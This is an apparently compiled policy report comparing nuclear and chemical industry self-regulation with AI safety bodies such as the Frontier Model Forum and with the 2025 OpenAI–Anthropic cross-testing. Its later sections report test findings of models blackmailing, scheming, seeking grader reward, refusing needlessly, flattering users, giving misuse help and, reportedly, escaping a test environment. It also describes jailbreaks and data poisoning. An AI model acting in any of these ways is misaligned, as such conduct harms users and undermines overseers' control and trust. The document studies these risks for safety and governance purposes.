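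The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, used data on 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of roughly 69 percent. As an instrument for membership, they used the regulatory pressure on a firm over its pollution, which could push the firm to join but should not directly affect accidents.

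A plausible reason the programme affected accidents and pollution differently is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and hurts its own workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. Companies already wanted fewer accidents, so advice from their peers was useful. They had less reason to act on advice about pollution, and membership may have shielded them from complaints.

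The pollution studies and the accident study tested a programme that has since changed. By October 2002, when the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported on Lenox's findings, the association had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders verified. Outside certification partly provides what King and Lenox thought was missing, an informed outsider who can expose members that fall behind. Poor results from the 1990s are therefore only weak evidence against the later version. Economists also disagree about voluntary pollution programmes in general. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe one group of studies that finds them quite effective and another that finds them ineffective or even counterproductive.

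### The threat of a law and the presence of a regulator

Companies often regulate themselves to keep the government from doing it. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) traces Responsible Care to the public's low opinion of the chemical industry. The trade magazine Chemical Processing repeats the view that chemical companies acted quickly after Bhopal to head off "an avalanche of regulation", but they adopted the programme nearly five years after the accident. The nuclear utilities set up their own safety body about nine months after Three Mile Island. That accident happened at a US plant much like their own, and each utility needed a federal licence to keep operating.

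The threat of a law may get a programme started without making it effective. Once the pressure eases, nobody has to check whether members keep their promises. INPO's members, by contrast, already faced what King and Lenox, borrowing Rees's phrase, call a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", a regulator that could act on a bad inspection.

It also helps if the safety body has no other job. The commission that investigated Deepwater Horizon considered INPO, which works only on nuclear safety, a possible model for offshore drilling. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reports that the commission doubted the American Petroleum Institute could police its own members, although it considered the institute reliable at setting standards. The chemical association had a similar difficulty, since its original purpose was to protect its members from harmful regulation.

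### How long government rules take

The best evidence on how long federal safety rules take to write comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets standards for nearly all US workplaces. The Government Accountability Office's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) examined the 58 significant standards that OSHA completed between 1981 and 2010. They took an average of seven years and nine months from the first public notice to the final rule. The fastest took 15 months. The slowest, a standard for scaffolds on construction sites, took 19 years, from July 1977 to August 1996.

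Experts and officials gave GAO three main reasons:

- Laws and presidential orders since 1980 have added steps. OSHA may have to consult a panel of small businesses, for example, which takes several months, and getting approval for a survey of an industry takes at least a year.
- Priorities shift, and work on one urgent standard can stop work on several others.
- Courts demand a lot of evidence. OSHA has to show, industry by industry, that employers can meet a standard and afford it. To find out, it usually depends on employers who are willing to let its staff visit.

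Most of the 93 months went by before OSHA had even published a proposal. From proposal to final rule took 39 months on average.

Deadlines helped speed up the standards. Congress or the courts set them for nine standards, which took 55 months on average, compared with about 100 for the other 49. At least three of the nine were also exempt from some of the usual steps. But haste had its own risks. The fastest standard, a 1989 update of chemical exposure limits, took 15 months, and a court later struck it down entirely.

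OSHA is also slow for a federal agency. It takes 50 percent longer than the EPA to set a standard, and other agencies are quicker still, according to EHS Today's *GAO Chief*. But OSHA was not always far behind the industry. Its standard for plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals took a little over four years and became final in February 1992, 28 months after the chemical industry adopted Responsible Care. Unlike the Responsible Care codes, the standard covered companies outside the industry association.

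The NRC moved much faster after Three Mile Island. In May 1979 it issued orders that kept reactors of the same make shut until their operators had made specified changes. It asked for comments on new emergency-planning rules in July 1979 and published the final rules in August 1980. They took effect that November, 19 months after the accident. INPO, the industry body, had completed its first pilot inspection by March 1980, which put it perhaps eight months ahead, a small lead compared with OSHA's average of nearly eight years. An existing regulator that has to answer for a recent disaster can make rules almost as quickly as the companies can act, and it can issue orders even sooner.

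### Would AI developers behave like nuclear utilities?

AI governance researchers draw heavily on nuclear power. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes work that treats the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, nuclear liability law and the reporting of nuclear incidents as possible models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also cites aviation and nuclear energy as sources of lessons on sharing safety information.

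Some of the conditions also apply to AI. There are even fewer frontier developers than there were nuclear utilities, which makes it easier for them to monitor one another. A catastrophe caused by one company's model would probably lead to public anger and new laws affecting all of them, so careful developers have a reason to care about careless ones, as the utilities did.

The analogy with AI is weakest on competition. King and Lenox note that regulation had reduced economic competition among nuclear operators. In December 1979 President Carter also urged the agencies that set electricity rates to let utilities promptly recover the cost of safety spending. A utility that shut a reactor for repairs lost money but did not lose its customers to the utility in the next state, whereas a frontier AI developer that delays a model may lose both customers and researchers to a rival. A RAND study of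 security rules in seven US frameworks cites such competitive pressure as a reason to doubt that self-regulation is adequate for frontier AI.

Shared reputation is also a less reliable incentive when companies compete. A disaster would hurt every developer, but a smaller failure might send customers to a rival that looks safer. Developers then have a reason to publicise one another's problems, which is useful to the public but makes confidential peer inspection harder.

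Inspectors would also have a harder job in AI. A reactor's design stays much the same for decades, so an inspection every 24 months can keep up with it. Several generations of AI models can appear in those 24 months. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) calls audits before release a moving target for this reason, and adds that what an AI evaluation should measure is more contested than an airworthiness standard. INPO could send in experienced operators who knew what a well-run plant looked like, but nobody has comparable experience of running a very capable AI system safely for years.

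An INPO for AI is still possible, but policy would have to create some of the conditions that INPO inherited. Shared liability or compulsory mutual insurance, the scheme Trout favours, could give developers a financial stake in one another's conduct. A regulator with the power to halt a deployment could back the inspectors. Without those two elements, a safety body for AI developers would be more like Responsible Care in the 1990s. That programme's record suggests the body might be reasonably good at preventing failures that hurt the developers themselves but bad at preventing harm to everyone else.

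### The four measurements

| Measurement | INPO | Responsible Care |
|---|---|---|
| From proposal to founding or adoption | April–May to December 1979: 7 to 8 months | No firm date for the first US proposal; adopted in October 1989, nearly 5 years after Bhopal |
| From there to working staff, money or legal force | By March 1980, at most 3 months later, 36 staff and payments from 54 utilities | A condition of membership in the trade association; no legal force |
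| From founding or adoption to the first research output | First pilot inspection completed by March 1980: at most 3 months | No joint research programme; King and Lenox's independent study appeared in 2000, about 11 years later |
| From that output to companies being bound by it or acting on it | No single date; several companies shut plants or delayed opening them during INPO's first 15 years | Compulsory outside verification of security by October 2002, about 2 years after the study and 13 after adoption; no evidence that the study caused it |

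## The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body for frontier AI developers, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum publishes guidance on safety practices, runs a fund for outside research, and gives members a private channel to warn one another about weaknesses and dangerous capabilities in AI models. It does not have inspectors like INPO's or a laboratory like SEMATECH's.

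### A quick start

The four founders announced the forum on 26 July 2023. The week before, President Biden had met them and three other AI companies to seek voluntary safeguards and discuss future regulation, according to AIwire's *Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic Form Coalition for Responsible AI* (2023). The prospect of regulation may well have hurried them.

Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, a joint statement by the companies, set out the forum's work for its first year. The forum would identify good safety practices, coordinate research, and create secure ways for companies and governments to share information about risks. The research would start with a public library of evaluations, which are structured tests of a model's abilities or behavior. OpenAI's Anna Makanju called the forum "well-positioned to act quickly".

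The forum did find a director and money quickly. On 25 October 2023 the founders appointed Chris Meserole, who had run an AI policy programme at the Brookings Institution, and announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. They also released the forum's first paper, a shared definition of red teaming (probing an AI system for harmful capabilities or outputs). Three months earlier the companies had promised the White House that they would help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities in their systems. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* describes the fund as an important part of keeping that promise, so the government deserves some of the credit for the fund.

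The forum's second paper took another six months. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 short issue briefs and five longer technical reports released by the end of July 2026. The first four technical reports, published between April and August 2025, explain how to carry out a safety framework, a document in which a developer says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. A typical framework sets a threshold, such as a model's ability to give serious help with a cyberattack, and commits the developer to extra safeguards for any model that reaches it. These reports may help a developer write a better framework, but outsiders can't use them to check whether a particular member follows its own.

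### What the fund paid for

The AI Safety Fund supports researchers outside the companies. The four founding companies paid into it, as did the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn. They announced one total for all the donors, which doesn't show how much the companies gave. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* for 2024–2025 puts the fund at $12 million. The fund has made two rounds of grants.

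| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Researchers invited by the fund | 11 projects from more than 100 proposals |
| Open call | None | Late 2024, closing in January 2025 |
| Grants | From April 2024 | November 2025 |
| Total | $4 million to 12 recipients | More than $5.2 million to 11 recipients |

In October 2023 the founders expected to call for proposals within a few months and make grants shortly afterwards. The fund kept roughly to that timetable by approaching researchers itself, as the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* explains. Its open competition began about a year later than planned and took about another year to produce grants. In June 2025, five months after the deadline for proposals, the Meridian Institute, which ran the fund, announced that it was closing. The forum then took over the fund. The handover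 probably explains some of the delay, but not the months before it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the second round's projects. Apollo Research is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme, or covertly pursue their own goals. The University of Illinois is testing the cybersecurity risks of agents that can operate a computer. Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. Other grants fund work on biological threats and on systems in which many AI agents interact.

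At first, the fund paid only for research on models already deployed. Outside researchers could therefore use its money to build a test, but only the developer could run that test on a new model early enough for the results to affect the release.

The best-documented result of the first round is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio created to find out whether an AI model could help someone do dangerous work with viruses. Its 322 expert-validated questions, with original photographs and microscope images, measure how well a model can troubleshoot practical problems in virus research. Such help is useful to a legitimate laboratory and potentially to someone making a weapon.

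SecureBio finished the test in the first half of 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*. That was 9 to 14 months after the first grants and less than two years after the forum's founding. Companies' safety teams, regulators and academics can use the test. The forum's annual report does not mention any member making a decision because of the test.

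The grants in the two rounds come to about $9.2 million, or $400,000 each on average. The forum says it has allocated more than $10 million, but it also funds some researchers directly, which may explain the difference. The forum's operating revenue was $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. It spent 55 to 61 percent of its total outlay in those years on programmes and most of the rest on administration. INPO had $11 million for 1980, its first full year, when a dollar bought much more.

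These sums are hard to compare with the members' spending on their own safety research, which they rarely publish. Anthropic's figure of 6 percent is a share of its research computing and can't be converted to dollars without knowing the total bill. The fund is tiny compared with the companies' overall investment. US AI companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and other infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. $100 billion is more than 8,000 times the size of the fund.

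Competitors acting alone underfund research with high spillovers, such as SecureBio's test. The founders paid for the test together, but $12 million, some of it from philanthropists, probably covers only a small part of the shortfall.

### What members tell one another

All six members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. It covers three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes as follows:

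- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security. They include jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the material a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Members can share who the attackers may be and how they operate.
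- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Only member companies may see this information, and they may use it only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including evaluations, safeguards and preparation for incidents. If one member discovered that a series of innocent-looking requests gets its model to write malware, it could send the requests to the other five, who could try them on their own models and train those models to refuse. They could not use the same material to improve their models' programming for customers.

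The forum says its legal and technical systems keep the exchange confidential, protect members' intellectual property and ensure that they comply with antitrust law, but it describes those systems only in general terms. The narrow categories presumably help with antitrust compliance because they leave little room to discuss prices or product plans.

The agreement's existence and rules are much better documented than its effects. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had supported their efforts to make models safer. The forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which could serve harmless or harmful purposes. In May the forum described the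 results as "concrete safety and security improvements". Neither account gives the number of items exchanged or names a model that a company changed because of them.

One use of the channel has outside confirmation. In April 2026 the press reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the forum about adversarial distillation. Distillation means training a new model on a stronger model's answers, which is usually much cheaper than building an equally good model from scratch. It is adversarial when done without permission, and the three companies wanted to catch Chinese competitors they suspected of this. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the forum declined to comment.

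This cooperation has a safety purpose, since a copied model may acquire the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. It also protects the companies' income. US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American laboratories billions of dollars a year in profit, according to a source who had seen the findings. The members therefore had a strong commercial reason to cooperate in the best-confirmed case, much as SEMATECH's members did when facing Japanese competition. The case is weaker evidence that they would share a finding that only cost them money.

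The founders also wanted the forum to share information with governments. In May 2026, nearly three years later, it was still exploring how to do so. But many developers have their own voluntary channels to the US government, as Meserole told a congressional subcommittee that June.

### Why the agreement took 20 months

The founders called for a way to share information in July 2023, and by October the forum was developing a process for disclosing vulnerabilities. Members signed an information-sharing agreement 20 months after the founding. The forum said at the time that it had spent the past year working with members' experts and lawyers to decide what members could share and to arrange legal protections. The main legal work therefore began about eight months after the founding.

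A new organisation would have needed some of those eight months to set itself up, and it had no director for the first three. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, shortly after the legal work started, so the terms had to satisfy six companies instead of four.

In the meantime, as a partial substitute, the forum helped notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaking vulnerabilities and OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models. The companies were making this information public anyway, so sharing it required much less legal protection than sharing a secret.

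Antitrust law was one of the lawyers' concerns. In *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), the forum's director was still asking for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. But even with a complete antitrust exemption, the companies would have had other reasons for caution.

### Obstacles besides antitrust

A warning about a model can reveal trade secrets. To explain why a jailbreak works, a developer may have to describe the safeguard it defeats, and rivals can learn from a report of a dangerous capability how good an unreleased model is. AT&T similarly worried about revealing its chipmaking process at SEMATECH. Limits on how recipients use shared information help, but researchers can't forget a rival's method once they have read about it.

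Companies may still find it easier to share research privately than to publish it. A contributor to the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* suggests that a laboratory's legal and communications staff might let researchers send sensitive work to other laboratories but not publish it, because private sharing carries less risk of bad publicity. If so, laboratories could use the forum's channel to share research that would otherwise stay inside one company, though the public would not see it.

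Some findings are dangerous to publish. With the fund's support, the company Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts to test whether models help people make bacterial weapons. It finished them in the first half of 2025, around the same time as SecureBio's virology test. When the forum issued its annual report, in November 2025 at the earliest, the prompts and the research based on them were still awaiting a review of whether publication would help attackers. The forum has proposed dividing the results of biological evaluations into three tiers: for the public, for trusted experts and for the company alone. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that the fewest outsiders will be able to check the most alarming results.

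Sharing warnings can also create legal risks for companies. Suppose a company learns from a competitor on 1 March that a jailbreak probably works on its own model. In April someone uses the jailbreak to attack a hospital, and the company fixes the problem on 1 May. Anyone suing the company could use the March message as evidence that it knew about the problem. The competitor has also created a written record of a flaw in its own model. The forum acknowledges that companies will share less if they fear legal liability, penalties from regulators or a loss of competitive advantage. It asks governments not to let participation in a sharing scheme trigger a legal duty to report incidents, since companies would then hold information back. Meserole also wants clarity about when the public could obtain information that companies volunteer to government agencies.

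Another obstacle is that companies define risks differently. All six members have published frameworks that treat advanced cyberattacks as a key risk, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that it can be hard to set thresholds and to tell when a model has reached one. Two companies can both promise extra safeguards for dangerous models but disagree about which models are dangerous. The forum did not report an emerging consensus on a core threshold in biology until May 2025.

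The forum's latest attempt at a common measure is a scale for rating jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. It released the first version in the autumn of 2026. As Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* explains, each jailbreak gets a score from 0 to 3 on four counts:

- how much it adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools
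- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how easy it is to use
- how easy it is to discover

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical, with the first score limiting how far the others can move the result. A jailbreak that gets a model to knock a website offline would get a first score of 0 if attackers could already buy a service that does the same, and a higher one if it enabled a more powerful attack than they could buy. The comparison is with existing models and tools, so the same jailbreak could get a lower score in 2028 as these improve.

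Five of the Frontier Model Forum's six members endorsed the jailbreak rating scale in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. The forum is still testing whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that Anthropic had published its own draft scale by early July. One company can define its terms faster than six can agree on them, but companies need shared definitions to compare their findings.

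Members may also contribute unequally, because a company with more users and a larger security team will probably discover more attacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* criteria require a company to take part in the forum's activities and support its work financially for at least three years, but they set no minimum for the information it contributes. A member could in principle read everyone else's warnings and send few of its own, although in a group of six the others would probably notice.

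The companies outside the forum may be a bigger problem. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer is a member. To join, a company must show a record of safety work, so a developer with poor safeguards would struggle to qualify even though it may need the forum's warnings most. In February 2026 the forum said it intended to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

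### Lobbying and enforcement

On the day the forum launched, *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be* (Confino, 2023) described it as possibly the first true AI lobby. It has the legal form of one, since it is registered under the section of the US tax code that covers trade associations. Its operating board consists of representatives of its members, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, and at least four of the six work in policy or public affairs. The founders also promised an advisory board with a range of perspectives, but the annual report names only the companies' representatives.

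The forum replies that it does not lobby and has a policy against it. Meserole told Congress that he would refrain from advocating specific policy measures, but in the same testimony he urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information instead of creating entirely new ones. That is policy advice, and it favours arrangements the members already control, though it may also be good.

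Weak enforcement is the more serious criticism. A member must have a process for reviewing the safety of its models, and must show that this process may lead it to delay or suspend a deployment. A company can meet that condition without ever delaying a model. Members also do not have to follow the forum's guidance or fix a flaw that another member reports. The forum has no equivalent of INPO's grades or of the regulator that backs them.

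The forum answers that sharing information and enforcing rules are different jobs. In its May 2026 brief, it argues that sharing depends heavily on trust and quickly loses its value if participants expect punishment, so formal reports of serious incidents should go to an authority through a separate system. Aviation's split between confidential reporting to NASA and enforcement by the FAA supports the argument. This is a good reason for the forum not to enforce rules itself, provided that another body does.

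Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the forum's founders, are planning a separate safety standards body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The plan suggests that they don't expect the forum to do everything.

### The four measurements

The forum's first paper defined a term and contained no new evidence about models, so the third row also lists the date of the virology test, the first result outsiders could use to examine a model.

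| Measurement | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|
| From proposal to founding or adoption | No firm date for the first proposal; the companies announced the forum on 26 July 2023, the week after meeting President Biden |
| From there to working staff, money or legal force | July to October 2023: 3 months to a director and a pledge of more than $10 million; about 8 months to the first grants |
| From founding or adoption to the first research output | July to October 2023: 3 months to the definition of red teaming. July 2023 to the first half of 2025: 17 to 23 months to the virology test |
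| From that output to companies being bound by it or acting on it | No duty to act and no dated decision based on the virology test. The forum reported safety improvements from shared information in February 2026, 11 months after the sharing agreement, without dated examples |

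## Tests and papers shared between rival developers

In June 2025, three months after the Frontier Model Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement, two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, began testing each other's models. Each used its own researchers and mostly its existing tests, without creating a new organisation. Both published their findings on 27 August.

### The exchange of summer 2025

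Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which answer directly, and o3 and o4-mini, which reason in writing before they answer. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models were already on the market, and the testers used them through the API, the interface for outside programmers.

Each company also relaxed some safety filters that run outside its model, because they would have blocked many of the other's test requests. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, stress that the results therefore describe the models themselves. In ChatGPT, a filter might have stopped the worst answers.

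OpenAI could read Claude's written reasoning and published extracts from it, but Anthropic had to leave out any test that relied on a model's private reasoning. An outsider, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, helped to arrange the exchange, according to Anthropic's acknowledgements. Apollo had worked with OpenAI on its tests for scheming.

Anthropic's most laborious test used an AI agent built on a version of Claude Opus 4 that does not refuse requests. The agent started from 250 short instructions, playing a user and inventing situations for the model under test. Another copy of Claude scored the transcripts, usually without information about which model had produced them. The misuse scores were averages across about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns.

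GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worst on misuse. When their standing instructions encouraged cooperation, they gave detailed help with making drugs and bombs and with planning attacks on sporting events. A simple direct request was usually enough. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more, and Claude Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3.

Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning it flattered users or agreed with them too readily. Sometimes the models encouraged delusions, usually after pushing back and suggesting help in the first few turns. One simulated user, apparently coming off an antipsychotic drug, said a friend could put out streetlights by walking under them, and GPT-4.1 praised the user's courage. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 encouraged delusions most often.

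OpenAI tested whether Claude would follow its standing instructions when a user tried to override them, resist jailbreaks, avoid inventing facts and refrain from scheming. These are some of the main figures from both sides:

| Test | Run by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Needless refusals in extreme scenarios | Anthropic | o3: about 4% of conversations; Claude Sonnet 4: under 1% |
| Blackmail in a fictional scenario | Anthropic | o3: 9% of attempts; o4-mini: 1% |
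| Clear errors in using software tools | Anthropic | GPT-4o and o3: about 6% of conversations |
| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | o3 and both Claude models: no failures |
| Refusing factual questions, with no web access | OpenAI | Claude models: up to 70% |

A refusal is better than a false answer, so the 70 percent refusal rate is not as bad for Claude as it looks. According to OpenAI (2025), Sonnet 4 refused 81 percent of the questions about music and got a quarter of the rest right, while Opus 4 refused 62 percent and got half of the rest right. Out of 100 such questions, Sonnet 4 would give about 5 right answers and 14 wrong ones, and Opus 4 would give 19 of each. Sonnet's extra caution would prevent five errors but also lose 14 correct answers. OpenAI's models nearly always tried to answer, so they got more right and more wrong. These questions are almost trivial for current models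 with web access.

### How far to trust the comparison

Both companies warned against using the results to rank their models. Each had developed its tests on its own systems, which distorts comparisons in ways that are hard to correct. Anthropic ran most of its tests through software built for Claude, which almost certainly caused the many tool errors by OpenAI's models. It also had to alter the blackmail scenario for o3 and o4-mini, so their figures can't be compared with the other models' figures. OpenAI had designed almost all its scheming scenarios to catch its own smaller reasoning models. It ran each of 13 scenarios 100 times per model and found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

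Automatic scoring also introduced errors. In one jailbreak test, OpenAI asked the models 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways. The Claude models seemed slightly weaker than o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's researchers read the answers and concluded that most of the gap came from the automatic grader's mistakes. The grader often marked a polite redirection as a failure because the model hadn't bluntly refused.

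Even Anthropic's tests gave conflicting results for o3. With the first auditing agent, o3 often matched or outperformed the best Claude models, but with a second agent, which chose its own lines of attack, it showed no advantage over the Claude 4 models. Findings that a model *can* do something, such as help plan an attack, are much more reliable than any ranking of the models.

The testing didn't take long. Each of the second agent's investigations lasted about half an hour, so running 50 on each of six models takes about 150 hours, and computers can run them in parallel. The tests ended in early July, and the companies published the results about seven weeks later. By then both had newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, which the exchange had not covered.

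Both companies said they had learned from the exercise, and Anthropic said it had improved its tests. But neither company attributed a specific change in a model to the exercise, and OpenAI said the problems Anthropic found largely matched its existing research priorities. OpenAI said GPT-5 did better on sycophancy and misuse, and Claude Opus 4.1 also improved on both, but the companies may have made these improvements without the exercise.

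OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run and thought common software would make the next round easier. But Bowman and colleagues expected such exchanges to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take a lot of organising. They thought it would often be more practical to publish the tests for anyone to run, as Anthropic has done with several of its own.

### The plan for a second exchange

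No second round of results has appeared. That August, before the companies published the first round, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools over a suspected breach of its terms of use, according to Mezha.Media's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*. The joint tests were already over, but the dispute showed how easily one company could end such an arrangement.

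OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a more formal deal in 2026, first reported that September in The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Lawyers for both companies had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier that year, according to a Taiwanese summary, 聯合新聞網's *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

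Accounts of what happened next conflict. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* said the talks were still under way. AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* said it was unclear whether the companies had finalised the agreement before a series of security incidents at OpenAI, including one in which a model escaped its test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, reported from a podcast's summary that the companies had abandoned the deal at the contract stage, for unknown reasons. All these accounts seem to come from The Information's single unnamed source. No signed agreement has come to light since, so the plan probably lapsed.

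Ehsan suggests several reasons why a company's lawyers might advise against such a deal. A rival learns where the model fails, and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper copy. Revealing a weakness harms the company immediately, while the safety benefit is spread across everyone. These worries don't fully explain why a pilot went ahead and a contract apparently didn't, because they must have existed in 2025 too, and the proposed terms covered only models already on sale.

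Legal liability may explain more, because a rival's written findings, like warnings shared through the forum, could become evidence against a company that releases the model anyway. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both, sees this as an advantage of cross-testing because the threat of enormous liability would make developers listen. A developer's lawyers could see the same threat as a reason not to sign a testing agreement. If a rule applied to every developer, the companies that agree to testing would at least not be the only ones with such records.

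Musk has proposed cross-testing on a much larger scale. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* reports that in July 2026 Musk called for rival laboratories to review each other's models before release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort. That September he named xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four Chinese companies as participants. He said the rivals had not agreed, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*.

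Testing rivals' models before release would matter more than the 2025 exchange did, because a bad result could still delay the model. It would also give competitors influence over one another's release dates. A developer might exaggerate a rival's problems, or two large developers might test each other leniently and use their mutual approval to keep smaller companies out.

### Papers with authors from several companies

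Joint papers are easier to arrange, because researchers can agree on a question without their employers agreeing on much else. How much the researchers can find out depends on what their employers let them use.

During reinforcement learning, a stage of training, a grader scores a model's attempts and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The model might learn to work out what the grader wants instead of learning to do the task properly. Apollo Research and OpenAI studied this danger in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), using four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of o3 that included no safety training. The researchers taught each checkpoint that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, then observed which it followed. The later checkpoints followed the grader more.

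Outsiders could not have done this study alone, because only OpenAI had the checkpoints. An earlier study of training models not to scheme had already used two of the four checkpoints, so Apollo's relationship with OpenAI has lasted longer than the exchange with Anthropic. Apollo is now one of four outside evaluators with access to OpenAI's internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo is probably easier to trust with such material because it does not sell a competing model.

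Theoretical work on the same question needs less from the companies. *Physics of RL*, a post by a single researcher, uses a toy model to study when reinforcement learning favours reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader rewards and aiming for that. Its hypothesis is that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, because guessing what the grader rewards can help on every task, while a trick for solving chess puzzles helps only on chess puzzles.

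In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still win if the training is diverse enough. The boundary between winning and losing is roughly a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in reward-seeking's starting frequency requires diversity to rise by about the same factor each time. To test whether real models behave like this, researchers would want training runs like o3's.

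Other joint work has not required developers to share secrets. In 2025, researchers from several laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote a paper arguing that reading a model's written reasoning is an effective but fragile way to catch scheming. In his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Clark describes a position paper by people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities on building AI that helps people live good lives. Such papers can help companies agree on terminology and priorities, but they provide little new evidence about any model.

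Researchers can also study rivals' models without asking for special access. Participants in an Anthropic fellowship worked with Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company, on more than 300,000 scenarios that force a model to choose between competing principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them. The study covered twice as many companies as the 2025 exchange. It also found contradictions in a model specification, the document in which a developer describes how its model should behave.

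### MLCommons and a test that stays in place

MLCommons is an open consortium of companies, universities and other organisations, best known for tests that compare the speed of AI hardware. It announced a working group on AI safety in October 2023, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the first participants. In April 2024 the group released a trial benchmark, version 0.5, which covered seven kinds of hazard. MLCommons withheld the names of the models it had tested and warned against using the trial to judge whether a system was safe. It released the full version, AILuminate 1.0, in December 2024, with results for named models.

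AILuminate tests how a chatbot responds to requests in 12 hazard categories, which fall into three groups:

- Physical hazards are violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons, such as chemical or biological ones.
- Non-physical hazards are non-violent crimes, hate, defamation, and violations of privacy or intellectual property.
- Contextual hazards are sexual content and specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice, which are acceptable in some products and not in others.

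The benchmark has about 24,000 prompts. Half are for practice, and MLCommons has published a sample of these. It hides the other half, which it uses for the official grade, because a developer that knew those prompts could train its model to do well on them without making it any safer. Several language models that MLCommons trained for the purpose then judge whether each response violates the benchmark's rules. People could not read so many responses for every new model, but automatic judges make mistakes, as OpenAI's did with Claude.

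The grade compares a model with a reference built from small, openly available models. Suppose that the reference gives 240 violating responses to 12,000 hidden prompts, or 2 percent (the figures are invented):

| Grade | Rule | Violating responses in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% of all responses | Fewer than 12 |
| Very good | Under half the reference's rate | 12 to 119 |
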